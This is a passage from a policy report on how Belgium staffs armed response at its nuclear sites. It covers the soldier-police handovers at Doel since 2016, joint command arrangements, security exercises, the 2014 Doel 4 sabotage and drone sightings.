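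In late September 2026, the CNC and Police Scotland rehearsed their response to an armed attempt to steal a shipment from Dounreay, a scenario they had never tested before. *Armed police train for an attack on nuclear shipment from Dounreay* (nuclear-news, 2026), drawing on a BBC report, describes how the mock attackers crashed a car to stop the lorry on its way to the railway, and how police "arrested" a site employee in connection with the attack. An insider who knew the route and timing could remove much of the protection that secrecy gives a convoy. The exercise does not show how likely such an attack is, or that every shipment needs the same defence.

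The proposal seems reasonable for material that would be of little use to a thief and would do little harm if attackers damaged it. For anything more dangerous, Nuclear Transport Solutions should have to show that its alternative would stop the same attackers, especially because the IAEA expects compensating measures where transport guards are unarmed. The NDA has said it would make any changes with the government and regulators. If the regulator defined the lower-risk category, the company could save money on those shipments without deciding for itself which ones qualify.

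## Soldiers and federal police at Belgian plants since 2016

Belgium has no police force dedicated to nuclear sites, and it abolished its gendarmerie 25 years ago, according to The Brussels Times' *Minister shares vision for Belgian gendarmerie 2.0*. In 2016 the government decided to put an armed response force at its nuclear plants. It could use the federal police, who had no unit for this, or the army, which had few powers inside the country. It sent soldiers until the police could build a new unit. That unit needed almost seven years to take over at every site, and soldiers have returned twice since.

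### Unarmed guards and a surveillance video

Electrabel, a subsidiary of the French energy company Engie, operates Belgium's two nuclear power plants, at Doel in Flanders and Tihange in Wallonia. An unarmed private security force historically guarded them, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom. The army reinforced security at the plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident, according to The Brussels Times' *Army called in to protect Belgian nuclear plant*, but the plants still had no permanent armed force.

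American officials had long complained in private that nuclear and radioactive material in Belgium was vulnerable to theft. Security drills had shown that intruders could get into many nuclear sites quickly, so police coming from elsewhere might arrive after the thieves had left. Police face the same problem in the earlier worked example, where they are 19 minutes away and almost never arrive in time.

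In late November 2015, after that month's terrorist attacks in Paris, investigators searching a terrorism suspect's house in Belgium found a video of a senior nuclear official's comings and goings. Belgian regulators speculated that the suspects had wanted to kidnap the official or the official's family to get radioactive material, which could be used in a dirty bomb, from the research centre where the official worked. Some press reports went further. Business Standard's *Belgian military to patrol nuclear power stations* (2016) relayed a suggestion that terrorists might have been planning attacks on nuclear sites. The public evidence shows that someone watched one official, but not that anyone planned to storm a power plant.

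Soldiers at a plant also offer little protection against the crime the regulators had in mind, because an employee acting under such a threat would be an insider. But the video showed that terrorists had taken an interest in the nuclear industry, which made unarmed guards much harder to justify politically.

The government first responded on 22 December 2015, when the inner cabinet decided to create a directorate within the federal police to take over armed protection of sensitive places, according to the Police fédérale's *Brochure de présentation* (2025). The directorate would take years to build, so after journalists publicized the American criticisms, the government decided to send soldiers in the meantime.

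A spokesman for the foreign minister gave the Center for Public Integrity other reasons for the deployment: the IAEA had suggested it, Electrabel had requested it, and several other countries protected their plants in a similar way. Electrabel's request is notable because operators elsewhere have tended to resist the cost of more protection.

### The decision of 4 March and the bombings of 22 March

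Belgium's cabinet decided on 4 March 2016 to provide a rapid armed response around the country's nuclear sites. The army's mission, Operation Spring Guardian, began the next day with 140 soldiers, according to The Brussels Times' *Police take over the task of securing nuclear sites from the military*. It covered the Doel and Tihange plants and nuclear facilities at Mol, Dessel and Fleurus.

The army could move this fast partly because the 140 soldiers were a modest addition to the large operation in which it was already helping the police. Soldiers had patrolled Belgian cities, stations and airports since January 2015. SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Conseil des ministres du 4 mars 2016* (2016) records that the cabinet also extended that operation for a month at its 4 March meeting, with up to 1,000 soldiers, of whom up to 740 could be on the streets.

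Terrorists bombed Brussels on 22 March, 18 days after the decision on the nuclear sites. Security forces then increased surveillance at the plants, police and soldiers checked vehicles, and both power plants sent non-essential workers away. *Belgium beefs up security at nuclear plants*, a compilation by the American anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, reproduces the agency and newspaper reports from that day.

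The government sent the 140 soldiers to the nuclear sites because of the Paris attacks, the video and foreign advice. It added the vehicle checks and the partial evacuation as emergency measures after the Brussels bombings. Some later accounts confuse the two events. The Brussels Times, for example, wrote in 2023 that the soldiers went to the sites after the Brussels attacks.

### A police task that soldiers carry out

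In a September 2016 communiqué, *Prolongement du protocole pour la protection des sites nucléaires* (SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre), the cabinet said that only the police could be given the task of armed intervention at nuclear sites. As set out in a protocol between the army and the police, soldiers served there until the new police directorate was ready, under the responsibility and direction of the federal police.

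The communiqué gives no reason for the rule, but the reason may be legal. Belgian soldiers normally work inside the country in support of the police. Article 111 of the law on the integrated police, for instance, allows the head of the federal police to call on the army to support police missions. The government used it in March 2026 to send soldiers to synagogues and Jewish schools, according to BX1's *Des militaires seront déployés pour assurer la sécurité des synagogues*. Ministers have also been preparing a "Defence Codex" that would let soldiers intervene independently, which suggests that they cannot already do so.

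FOD Kanselarij van de Eerste Minister's *Nieuw protocol voor de beveiliging van nucleaire sites* (2017), a Dutch-language communiqué from the same office, seems to contradict the rule. It reports the cabinet's position that the task may not go to the police *alone*. This is probably a drafting or translation error, because the communiqué also keeps the soldiers under police direction and states that the police are expected to replace them.

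Belgian Defence, the ministry that runs the armed forces, describes the soldiers at nuclear sites as rapid reaction units that stand guard day and night and intervene immediately in an incident, "while waiting for the police". It gives more detail about a similar mission in Brussels railway stations, where soldiers can take temporary protection and security measures and stay until enough police are available, but arrests and investigations are police work.

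During an attack on a plant, the fighting would probably consist entirely of these temporary measures. The soldiers would have to interrupt and neutralize the attackers by themselves, and the police would arrive in time to make arrests. The rule that only the police can have the task therefore determines who is in charge and who answers for mistakes, but it has little effect on who would fight the attackers.

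Soldiers need to know in advance when they may fire without asking a police officer. Deciding whether to fire is already hard for French gendarmes, and Belgian soldiers must do it while working for another service, under an arrangement that treats them as temporary substitutes.

### Electrabel's bill

The cabinet settled the terms on 17 March 2016, and a protocol between Electrabel and the federal police took effect two days later. Under the protocol, the state bills Electrabel for the cost of protecting Doel and Tihange. The protocol does not cover the other sites, which Electrabel does not run.

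The protocol lasted three months and could be renewed for three months at a time. The cabinet approved one renewal in June 2016 and two more that September. In March 2017 it approved another three renewals, which extended the protocol to December, according to FOD Kanselarij van de Eerste Minister. In December 2017 it agreed a new protocol with Electrabel that covered protection by soldiers and later by the police. From September 2016 on, the cabinet justified the extensions by saying that the security situation at the sites had not changed.

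The communiqués do not give the amount. As a rough guide, if each soldier cost as much as a French gendarme at an EDF plant did in 2013, about €85,000 a year, the 140 soldiers would have cost about €12 million a year. Electrabel would have owed only the part for Doel and Tihange. The real figure could be quite different, because soldiers on a short mission need transport and accommodation but are already on the army's payroll.

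Short renewals let the government easily end the mission if the threat receded or the police were ready early. They also meant nobody had to decide how long soldiers should stay. A team that expects to leave in three months has little reason to learn the site thoroughly, and an operator has little reason to build permanent facilities for it.

### Building the police unit

The new unit is the Direction de la sécurisation, or DAB. Some English-language reports call it the protection directorate, but that name belongs to a separate federal police unit that mainly guards people. In May 2017 the cabinet approved a draft law giving the DAB 1,600 full-time posts, according to SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Création de la direction de la Sécurisation* (2017). Parliament passed the law that November.

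The DAB protects nuclear sites as well as royal palaces, NATO's installations, international institutions, courts and Brussels airport, and it moves prisoners. The government wanted one service to do these jobs so that fully trained police officers could return to work that needed their full powers. Most DAB members are therefore "security agents", a new grade with only some police powers. When an incident calls for a criminal investigation, another police service handles it, whereas a French gendarme at a nuclear plant can both guard the site and investigate.

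Belgian police distinguish between securing a site and guarding it. Securing is an armed police operation to prevent and respond to incidents. Guarding covers the measures that remain the site manager's responsibility, such as access checks and cameras, and is often done by a private company. The IAEA makes a similar distinction between a response force and guards. A plant can have both, so Electrabel still needed its private guards after soldiers or police arrived.

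In 2016 the government expected a specially trained police team with semi-automatic weapons to be ready the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium’s nuclear power stations soon to have anti-terrorist units*. The DAB did not open until 1 January 2019, with only 658 of its 1,600 posts (41%) filled. More than half of its staff came from the justice ministry's former security corps, which had worked in courts and moved prisoners.

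Soldiers were an obvious source of recruits for the nuclear posts because they already knew how to handle weapons and some had guarded the same sites. The DAB gave them priority in hiring, but only 32 joined, according to The Brussels Times' *New federal police security management unit is shorthanded*. Carlo Medo, a police union representative, blamed the unit's public image more than its budget. The mix of duties, which includes driving prisoners to court, may also have put soldiers off.

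The police took over from the army at Tihange in 2019. By the end of 2022 at most thirty soldiers remained, at Doel, Mol and Geel. Belgian Defence and press reports from the time say the mission ended on 31 December 2022, and the interior minister, Annelies Verlinden, told parliament about the handover soon afterwards. Belga News Agency's *Police unions to strike in dispute over nuclear safety handover* says instead that the police have been responsible since 2016 and took over from the army after the Brussels bombings. The later date is much better supported, since the cabinet still described the sites as under military protection in December 2017. Belga may have meant legal responsibility, which did lie with the police from the start.

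### Four months without soldiers

The army returned to Doel in early May 2023. The federal police had asked for help because they wanted more officers to search for cocaine at the port of Antwerp, and the cabinet agreed. Soldiers guarded the plant around the clock, with the police as reinforcements, which freed 50 police officers.

The threat to Doel had not grown, and a Belgian nuclear watchdog told the newspaper L'Écho that the danger revealed by the surveillance video had subsided. But the IAEA calls for a round-the-clock response force whether or not there is a specific threat, so somebody still had to fill the posts, and the police could give them up because the army was available.

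The DAB was also struggling with its other work. The Brussels Times' *Police security directorate needs another 307 agents* reported that it was short of 307 agents, or 22% of its staff, which implies a full strength of about 1,400, below the 1,600 the government had planned. Verlinden attributed the strain partly to the nuclear sites in Flanders, which had required many officers since January 2023, and also mentioned a new prison, several large trials and a growing number of detainees. She promised 240 recruits the next year, but the DAB would still have been 67 short even if nobody had left.

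Verlinden said that the DAB had to set priorities, and that its two main missions were moving detainees and policing the courts. This is understandable, because judges complain immediately when a defendant isn't brought to court, while an unfilled post at a nuclear plant almost never causes visible harm. In the DAB, unlike in the British CNC, nuclear security had to compete with tasks that the minister ranked higher.

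The soldiers left Doel on 1 May 2024, after exactly a year by Belgian Defence's dates.

### Operation Vigilant Protector

The government decided on 11 April 2025 to send soldiers back to the nuclear sites, this time to all of them. Interior minister Bernard Quintin and defence minister Theo Francken signed an agreement on 10 June. The cabinet approved the protocol on 27 June, and Operation Vigilant Protector began at Doel and Tihange on 1 July.

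The protocol allows the army to help the federal police provide an armed response at installations that use, produce or store nuclear material, according to SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Accord de protocole relatif à la sécurisation de sites nucléaires* (2025). It therefore keeps the 2016 principle that soldiers help with a police task. The cabinet announced the protocol without giving a cost or mentioning a bill for Electrabel.

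The army presented its plans for 2026 to a parliamentary committee in December 2025. The plans, set out in the Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Plan d’opérations 2026 Défense* (2025), give starting dates of 1 December 2025 for the Mol, Dessel and Geel area and 1 April 2026 for Fleurus. Belgian Defence's page on the operation still describes both as a later expansion, so it is not certain that the army kept to this timetable.

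The ministers again wanted to free police officers. The DAB was still short of staff, and police inspectors were covering jobs meant for others. According to The Brussels Times' *Military personnel to secure Belgium's nuclear sites*, the ministries said the change would release about 200 officers for Brussels and the rest of the country.

Published figures for the number of soldiers vary. The Brussels Times' *Military personnel to secure nuclear sites from 1 July* (2025) reported that between 200 and 300 were expected. In March 2026 Francken told parliament that 50 soldiers were guarding nuclear sites, according to The Brussels Times' *Soldiers to begin guard duty from Monday, starting with synagogues*. At about 5.2 people per permanent post, keeping 50 soldiers on duty at all times would take 260. The lower figure may therefore cover only the soldiers on duty at any one time, and the higher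 one everybody assigned to the mission.

The police unions issued a strike notice for 26 April to 5 May 2025 and complained that Quintin had announced the change without consulting them. They warned that the DAB would lose years of expertise, and that officers who had chosen to work at nuclear sites would have to transport prisoners or patrol ports. According to The Brussels Times' *Federal police up in arms over the transfer of nuclear safety*, some of these officers had left the army to take the job that the government was now giving back to the army.

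The unions were defending their members' working conditions, which also affect security. After 2025, a recruit has good reason to doubt that a nuclear post in the police will last. If the government ever wants the DAB to guard the sites again, it will have to recruit for posts that the police have already given up twice at Doel.

### More duties for the army in 2026

The army took on further work at home in 2026. After an attack on a synagogue in Liège, soldiers began guarding Jewish sites in late March, and in April about thirty soldiers started patrolling railway and metro stations in Brussels. On 18 September, the cabinet extended the station patrols by six months, according to The Brussels Times' *Federal government extends the military's presence on the streets* (2026).

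Francken told parliament in March that up to 200 soldiers would be on the streets at first, which would occupy 600 with rotations. He wanted the deployment to be temporary. The Brussels Times' *Deployment of soldiers on the streets of Brussels will begin today* quotes him as saying, "We can't deploy hundreds of soldiers in our streets every day". His ministry was also dealing with requests connected to Iran, the Gulf states, Congo, Ukraine and the Russian shadow fleet in the North Sea.

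Annick Ponthier, a member of parliament for the opposition party Vlaams Belang, called the street patrols a temporary fix for a lack of police and said that such tasks were not meant for soldiers. Axel Weydts, a member of parliament for a governing party, worried about the strain on military units and argued that Belgium should therefore not send troops to the Middle East. His argument shows the main drawback of guard duty at home, which adds little expense on paper but makes soldiers unavailable for the army's primary work.

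The legal basis was also unfinished. The government had hoped to complete the Defence Codex by the end of 2025, but in March 2026 Francken admitted that it still had to negotiate the text with trade unions, get advice from the Council of State, which reviews draft laws, and win parliament's approval. Until then, soldiers deployed within Belgium depend on police requests and protocols.

In November 2026 Francken and Quintin announced a provisional agreement on a new police unit with military training, which they nicknamed the "Gendarmerie 2.0". Francken defended the idea by pointing out that the army already regularly protects nuclear plants, metro stations and Jewish institutions (Business AM, *Francken en Quintin bereiken voorlopig akkoord over ‘Rijkswacht 2.0’*, 2026). He evidently did not expect the soldiers to leave the plants soon.

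The new unit will probably not replace them. Quintin wants a riot-control force that combines 400 militarily trained police officers with about 800 from existing units. He said that public order would always take precedence over its other support tasks, so it may be responding to a riot when someone attacks a plant. Belgium would regain something like a gendarmerie, but without platoons dedicated to particular plants, which are the part of the French system that matters here.

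### A stopgap or a permanent force

Doel shows most clearly what the changes of policy have meant for a single plant:

| Starting date | Armed response at Doel | Reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2016 | Soldiers, with the police gradually taking over | Paris attacks, the video and foreign advice |
| End of 2022 | Federal police | The DAB completed its takeover |
| May 2023 | Soldiers | The police wanted officers for the port of Antwerp |
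| May 2024 | Federal police | The soldiers' mission ended |
| July 2025 | Soldiers | The police were short of staff |

The responsibility changed hands four times in two and a half years. Each time, people who knew the buildings left, and their replacements had to learn the routes, alarms and radiation rules. Belgian Defence draws its teams from all branches of the armed forces, so some soldiers may arrive with little experience of fighting inside an industrial site. Good handovers and regular training on site can reduce this loss of knowledge.

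The main advantage of soldiers is that they can deploy quickly. In 2016 the army started its mission one day after the cabinet's decision, while the police finished taking over seven years after the inner cabinet's decision. Soldiers also come with weapons, a command structure and replacements for those who fall ill. When a plant closes, they can return to their units, whereas the CNC has to find new posts for its officers.

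An army is less dependable as a permanent solution because a European war or a wave of terrorism could increase the danger to nuclear plants and the demand for soldiers elsewhere at the same time. The police might then have to take the posts back at short notice, after their experienced people had moved on. Armed responders, whether soldiers or police, would also probably not have stopped the 2014 sabotage at Doel-4 or the drones described in Belga News Agency's *Drones sighted over Doel nuclear plant*.

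The availability of soldiers can also delay the permanent solution. The DAB's staff shortage would have been much more urgent for ministers if nobody else could have protected Doel. Because the army could, ministers could cover the shortage with soldiers instead of ending it. There is no way to know whether the DAB would otherwise have recruited faster, but the government twice used soldiers to free DAB officers for other work.

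As a compromise, Francken has proposed a territorial reserve that would take over guarding the nuclear sites and perhaps embassies. In June 2025 he hoped to set it up within two years. Reservists would not have to leave for foreign missions in the same way as regular soldiers, and those living nearby could return to the same site year after year. But if each served 360 hours a year (an invented figure, equal to thirty 12-hour shifts), one post staffed around the clock would need about 24 reservists, and fifty posts would need more than 1,200. All would need vetting, and each would have less practice than a full-time responder.

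Belgium could also keep the police unit but reserve some of its posts for nuclear sites, so that a minister could not move the officers to a port or a prison without replacing them first. EDF's payments work this way in France, but Electrabel's did not prevent the police from leaving Doel in 2023. Payment protects a post only if the contract specifies who must fill it, or if the nuclear regulator can object when the number of officers falls.

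Who pays for the guards may also change. Abbott reports in *How Belgium learned to love nuclear power* that Engie and the government are negotiating over how Belgium's plants will be run. If the state became the owner, billing the operator would mostly move public money from one budget to another, and the regulator would have to supply the pressure to keep the posts filled.

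## Joint command, exercises and the attacks a response force cannot stop

Electrabel's private guards, the army and the federal police would all respond to an attack on the Doel plant, and they have different employers, training and rules. An attack on a plant in Canada or France would soon involve a similar mixture, because the on-site forces there also rely on outside help. The operator and these forces have to decide in advance who does what, because there is no time to negotiate during a ten-minute attack.

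### What the operator and the outside force must agree

The IAEA wants them to write down their goals, their policy and their "concept of operations", the general way they intend to respond. The operator's contingency plan should also match the outside force's plan, because two plans can each look sensible and still conflict. For example, guards might have orders to fall back to the reactor building while the police have orders to treat anyone they meet there as an attacker.

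The officer in the central alarm station is responsible for assessing alarms and starting the response, so the agreement should let this officer call the outside force directly. Having to wake a manager for permission would give the attackers more time. The police have to accept that some calls will be false, because an officer who expects blame for a false call may hesitate over a real one.

Police need to know how many attackers there are, what tools, weapons and vehicles they have, and where to go, so a call that mentions only "intruders at the plant" doesn't help them much. The IAEA suggests measuring communication by how likely the message is to arrive accurately and how long it takes. For example, a message might pass from the alarm station to a police control room, then to a commander and then to the team. If each step preserved the essentials 95% of the time (an invented figure),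 the team would get an accurate message only 86% of the time. A direct radio link from the alarm station to the team would remove two of the three steps.

The IAEA also suggests radios that let any responder secretly send a duress signal. A responder threatened by attackers could then warn the others while appearing to cooperate.

Command should pass at a moment that everyone can recognise. France's rule is fairly clear: the platoon's commander directs the gendarmes inside the plant until the GIGN arrives and takes over. But "arrives" could mean when the GIGN's first vehicle reaches the gate or when its commander understands the situation. It would be safer for the incoming commander to announce the takeover by radio and for the alarm station to confirm it. The existing commander would stay in charge until then.

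Armed responders can't wait for a visitor's badge before entering a vital area, so the operator has to decide beforehand who will let them in. The IAEA wants responders to know the site, to know enough about radiation protection to work there, and to understand how sabotage might change the hazards. For example, a room that was harmless on an earlier visit may contain steam or an unshielded radiation source after an attack.

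Protecting the safety staff is harder to arrange. The police will want everyone to stay where they are until officers have searched the building, while the shift supervisor may need a technician at a pump immediately. The IAEA points out that the responses to the sabotage and to the resulting emergency may happen in the same places at the same time, but with different goals. The operator is supposed to protect emergency staff and equipment after sabotage, but it can hardly do this alone if the attackers are still armed. The agreement should provide armed escorts for technicians and name the person who decides when a repair is worth the risk.

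One practical solution is to direct the security and emergency responses from the same place. The IAEA allows the security response to be commanded from the plant's emergency response facility. A police commander and an emergency manager in the same room can settle disputes quickly, such as one about a pump.

France and Belgium charge the operator for the armed force, but the agreement also has to specify who pays for joint exercises, compatible radios and any equipment the police damage. Otherwise each side may wait for the other to pay, and the exercises are easy to postpone.

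### A handover at night

A hypothetical plant has unarmed guards and relies on a police unit ten minutes' drive from its main gate. Its barriers delay attackers by an average of 15 minutes after detection.

At 2:00 the alarm station officer sees two people cutting through the inner fence and calls the police. A guard follows the intruders at a distance. At 2:10 the police reach the main gate, where another guard has to let them in without the usual vehicle search. That guard also needs a way to check that they are police, such as a code that the two organizations change regularly.

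The guards' supervisor tells the police commander that the intruders have separated and that the cameras now show only one of them, so the description in the original call is out of date. A guard leads the officers through the site, and they reach the right building at 2:14.

The police arrive at the plant at 2:10 but cannot interrupt the attack until 2:14. By the method of the earlier worked example, a ten-minute response has a 0.82 chance of beating a 15-minute delay, while a 14-minute response has only a 0.56 chance. An agreement that promises police "at the site" within ten minutes therefore provides much less protection than it appears to.

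The handover could also go wrong if the supervisor thinks the police took command at the gate, but the police commander thinks the supervisor is in charge until the briefing ends. Nobody would then direct the guard following the intruders, and the guard could walk into the officers' line of fire. Distinctive clothing would help, provided attackers can't easily copy it.

Police radios may not work behind thick concrete. A guard with a plant radio could go with the officers, but an unarmed guard shouldn't have to enter a gunfight, so it would be better to test the police radios in every building beforehand.

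Smoke or a radiation alarm might also force the officer to leave the central alarm station just as the police need directions. The IAEA recommends arrangements to keep the station's functions going in an emergency, such as a backup station elsewhere. Staff there can routinely watch the same alarms and take over if the main station fails or is attacked.

After the shooting stops, detectives will want to preserve the scene, while engineers will want to repair the equipment that cools the fuel. Cooling has to come first, but staff can photograph the damage before they touch it if the plan includes this step.

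### What each kind of test can show

In a **tabletop exercise**, the people who would manage the response to an attack talk through an imaginary one together. It costs little and disrupts nobody's work. It works well for finding gaps in the agreement, such as two people each believing they are in command, but it can't show whether the radios work or whether officers can cross the site in four minutes.

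A **limited test** examines one part of the system. A guard might shake a fence to see whether the sensor reacts, or alarm station staff might make an unannounced call and time the answer. Operators can repeat such tests often enough to get a reliable average and see how much the times vary, and they can use the results directly to calculate whether the force will arrive in time. But parts that work well alone may still fail in combination, for instance if the officer who answers the call also has to open the gate.

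A **force-on-force exercise** puts trained mock attackers against the real guards and response force. It is the only one of these tests in which the defenders face opponents who react to their actions, so it gives the best evidence about neutralization. It still differs from a real attack because safety rules stop people from climbing dangerous structures or running through some areas, nobody fears death, and the defenders usually know that an exercise is coming. The plant needs a second armed team on duty during the exercise in case a real attack happens.

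INFCIRC/225 recommends performance tests of the response at least once a year where there is Category I material, which most power plants don't have, and suggests force-on-force exercises as one way to do them. It also recommends performance tests of protection against sabotage, but without an annual minimum. The IAEA's *Preparation, Conduct and Evaluation of Exercises to Test Security Contingency Plans* (2018) is a guide to organizing exercises at nuclear facilities.

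One exercise a year produces very little statistical evidence. A force that would defeat only 70% of attacks has a 17% chance of winning five exercises in a row. Even ten straight wins would rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below about 74%. A force that would defeat 95% of attacks has a 40% chance of losing at least one of ten exercises. These figures assume that the exercises are realistic and independent of each other. A regulator should therefore care less about the number of wins than about why the defenders lost and whether the operator fixed the cause.

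On a **peer review** mission by the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), foreign experts compare a state's laws, institutions and sites with the treaty and the guidance. They can spot a missing rule or an outdated practice that national officials have stopped noticing. They don't stage mock attacks, so their approval isn't evidence that the response force would defeat a real one.

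*Belgium's nuclear security scares*, a compilation by the anti-nuclear group WISE, reproduces the Center for Public Integrity's account of a Belgian drill in late 2009. Thirteen armed police units from the surrounding area responded to five mock attackers with rifles and small explosives. American officials who watched called the drill progress but urged the Belgians to learn from the tougher force-on-force exercises in the United States.

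The account omits when the police arrived and who won. Even with only two officers in each unit, the police would have outnumbered the attackers by five to one. But for a force that has to drive to the site, total size matters less than how many of the thirteen units would arrive before the attackers finished.

An IAEA team that visited Belgium's nuclear research centre and other sites in December 2014 concluded that the physical protection system was "robust", although it recommended improvements. Belgium then had no permanent armed force at any of its nuclear sites. The IAEA's guidance allows a state to bring its response force from elsewhere, but a reader who saw only the word "robust" might have assumed that the sites had a permanent one.

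Other national programmes publish even less about results. Canada holds monthly drills and joint exercises every two years but does not publish the outcomes. Britain publishes only a grade, and EDF only claims improvement.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a report that mock attackers had won by using a particular door would help real attackers. But a regulator could publish national totals without naming sites: how many force-on-force exercises took place, how many the defenders lost, and how many of the faults found were still uncorrected after a year. In a country with only one or two plants, even a total might identify the site, so a small group of members of parliament with security clearance, like the one some French politicians proposed, would be a better check.

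### An insider and an oil valve at Doel 4

Even a response force that wins every exercise can have nobody to fight in a real attack. On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium opened a valve on the system used to drain the steam turbine's lubricating oil if there is a fire. About 65,000 litres escaped in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The turbine ran without enough oil and was severely damaged. The reactor shut down automatically.

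The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the sabotage didn't cause a radioactive release. VRT NWS put the repairs at €30 million, and Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) reported that Electrabel could lose €40 million of income a month. The reactor restarted on 19 December, after about four and a half months offline. If both estimates were right, turning one valve cost around €210 million in repairs and lost income.

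Within days, the Belgian regulator thought that a worker had probably acted deliberately, as World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reported. Investigators also considered terrorism. They eventually concluded that the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. They found other suspicious acts, including switched-off pumps and glue in locks. After seven years, the investigating magistrate closed the inquiry without charging anyone.

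The saboteur didn't set off an intrusion alarm. Thirty-seven minutes would still have been plenty of time for a response force five minutes away to arrive, but the useful response was for a technician to close the valve.

Belgium's main change was a "four eyes" rule, which requires at least two people to be present in strategic areas. The Brussels Times reports that the plant introduced it only after the sabotage, and that no camera had covered the valve. According to Electrabel's *Doel 4*, the company also installed many more cameras, put extra locks on major installations, tightened access controls, barred staff from some areas, and worked to make all employees more aware of security.

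The two-person rule is probably the most useful of these because it can stop sabotage while it is happening. A camera may only help to identify the culprit afterwards, unless someone who understands the picture is watching it. When operators use the rule to watch nuclear material, the IAEA says both people need suitable training, a clear view of the material and of each other, and the ability to recognise an incorrect procedure. An accountant accompanying a turbine engineer would formally meet the rule but might not notice the engineer opening the wrong valve.

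Suppose one employee in a thousand were willing to sabotage the plant (an invented figure). If managers paired people at random, both members of a pair would be willing about once in a million pairings. The real chance would be higher, because saboteurs may recruit friends and arrange to work together. Managers can reduce this risk by changing the pairs often and not letting employees choose their partners.

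Engineers had installed the valve so that staff could quickly empty the oil into an emergency tank during a fire. An extra lock that stops a saboteur could also delay a firefighter, so safety and security staff need to choose it together.

Vetting also helps. WISE's compilation describes a worker at Doel who had links to a radical Islamist group and left to join militants in Syria in late 2012. It also reports that Belgium withdrew the security clearances of eleven workers at Tihange around the time of the Brussels bombings. Vetting might catch someone whose beliefs or contacts have changed, but is less likely to catch an employee with a private grudge. Nobody knows who opened the valve at Doel 4, so it is unclear whether better vetting would have prevented the sabotage.

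Doel 4 is the only reactor still in use at the site and should run until 2035, according to Omroep Brabant's *West-Brabant wil beter voorbereid zijn voor als het misgaat in kerncentrale*. Electrabel therefore has a strong commercial reason to prevent another such outage, even one that poses no radiological danger.

### Drones, confirmed and disputed

Small drones can fly over the fences and doors meant to give responders time. A drone can film a plant, distract its guards or carry something harmful, and a person watching from the ground may not know which. The police may also struggle to establish afterwards whether there was a drone at all.

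Energy Daily reported that around 20 unidentified drones appeared over French nuclear plants between October and December 2014. That December, Electrabel reported a drone over Doel, and prosecutors opened an investigation.

Drones returned to Doel on the evening of 9 November 2025. Engie first detected three and then saw five, and they stayed for about an hour, according to *Drones are an increasing security problem for nuclear power plants* (van Evert, 2025). Belga News Agency reported that Belgium's National Crisis Centre confirmed the incident. This is one of the better-supported sightings because the operator and the government both confirmed it, although a captured drone or an identified pilot would be stronger evidence.

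Sightings elsewhere that autumn are more doubtful. Belgian barracks reported 249 incidents. Military intelligence could not explain 42 of them, and defence minister Theo Francken told parliament that drones were the only plausible explanation for those, according to HeadTopics' *Intrusions de drones en Belgique*. The other 207, about five in six, were unfounded or had another explanation. The Brussels Times' *Francken under fire as investigation condemns his €50m anti-drone plan* reported that the Flemish broadcaster VRT had found no evidence of hostile drones over Belgian bases and airports. Francken and VRT could both be right if hobbyists were flying the drones.

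Similar doubts apply to drone reports across Europe. The Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 reports from 11 countries between August and November 2025 and found only four involving confirmed Russian drones, all in Poland, Romania or Moldova, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025). Trouw used the platform Dronewatch, whose own review found that many supposed drones were aircraft, helicopters, stars or planets.

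The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, disagreed in 2026 and blamed ships of Russia's "shadow fleet" for the drone incursions. The Aviationist's *New Report Blames Russia’s Shadow Fleet for Europe Drone Incursions* (2026) quotes its argument that European detection equipment was plainly inadequate at the time. If so, the lack of evidence is a poor reason to conclude that there were no drones, but the inadequate equipment doesn't show that Russia sent any.

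Better equipment has not yet solved Belgium's drone problem. The public broadcaster RTBF counted about 150 credible drone alerts in 2026 over or near military bases, nuclear installations and other sensitive places, according to dnoticias.pt's *Bélgica regista 150 alertas de drones em zonas sensíveis*. When drones repeatedly appeared near Charleroi airport that summer, police and soldiers brought detectors, a jammer and a surveillance aircraft, but they neither stopped a drone nor identified a pilot.

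**Who may stop a drone** depends on the place and the method. In autumn 2025 the Belgian army had orders to shoot down unknown drones over military air bases, according to the Ukrainian news report *Над АЕС у Бельгії зафіксовано три невідомі дрони* from Цензор.НЕТ. The reported order did not cover nuclear plants. The federal police have a drone interception team of around 30 certified officers, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Drones spotted over Belgian nuclear plant*. By the earlier staffing calculation, that is enough to keep five or six on duty at a time for the whole country.

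Nuclear operators in Belgium may now use jammers, which disrupt the radio signals that many drones depend on. According to The Brussels Times' *Drone-disrupting jammers to be used at nuclear plants*, the operator needs authorization from the telecommunications regulator, must judge each time that the benefit outweighs the harm to others, and must report each use within two hours. The government is cautious because jamming can also disrupt emergency calls, medical equipment and aircraft. Jamming a control signal won't stop a drone that its pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable.

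Shooting is riskier still. A rifle is a poor weapon against a small, fast object at night, and stray bullets could hit people on the ground. An order to shoot at anything unidentified could also get a helicopter crew killed. Gwendolyn Rutten, a Belgian member of parliament, said that the supposed drone in footage Francken was accused of leaking was a police helicopter.

The most dependable protection is physical. The IAEA suggests hardening buildings, rearranging sensitive equipment, hiding it from view, and adding barriers that can catch a missile or absorb a blast. These measures work regardless of who sent the drone or whether anyone detects it. Energy expert Luc Pauwels argued that drones pose no structural threat to the reactors at Doel because they were built to survive an aircraft crash. His argument covers only the reactors, so planners also have to assess pumps, electrical equipment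 and people outside the strongest buildings.

Sensors can also help, although the IAEA warns that operators must place radar and acoustic detectors carefully to avoid too many false alarms. After a credible sighting, police on the ground may be more useful than marksmen. At Borssele, the Dutch nuclear plant, officers found and checked several people flying drones in the no-fly zone on 9 November 2026, according to Drimble's *Dronepiloten gecontroleerd om vliegen in no-flyzone bij Borssele* (2026). The authorities had been less successful a year earlier, when a swarm of drones flew near the plant. Eight months after that incident, NL Times' *Unknown drones entered Borssele nuclear plant no-fly zone last year* (2026) still described the drones as unknown.

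### When the attacker is an army

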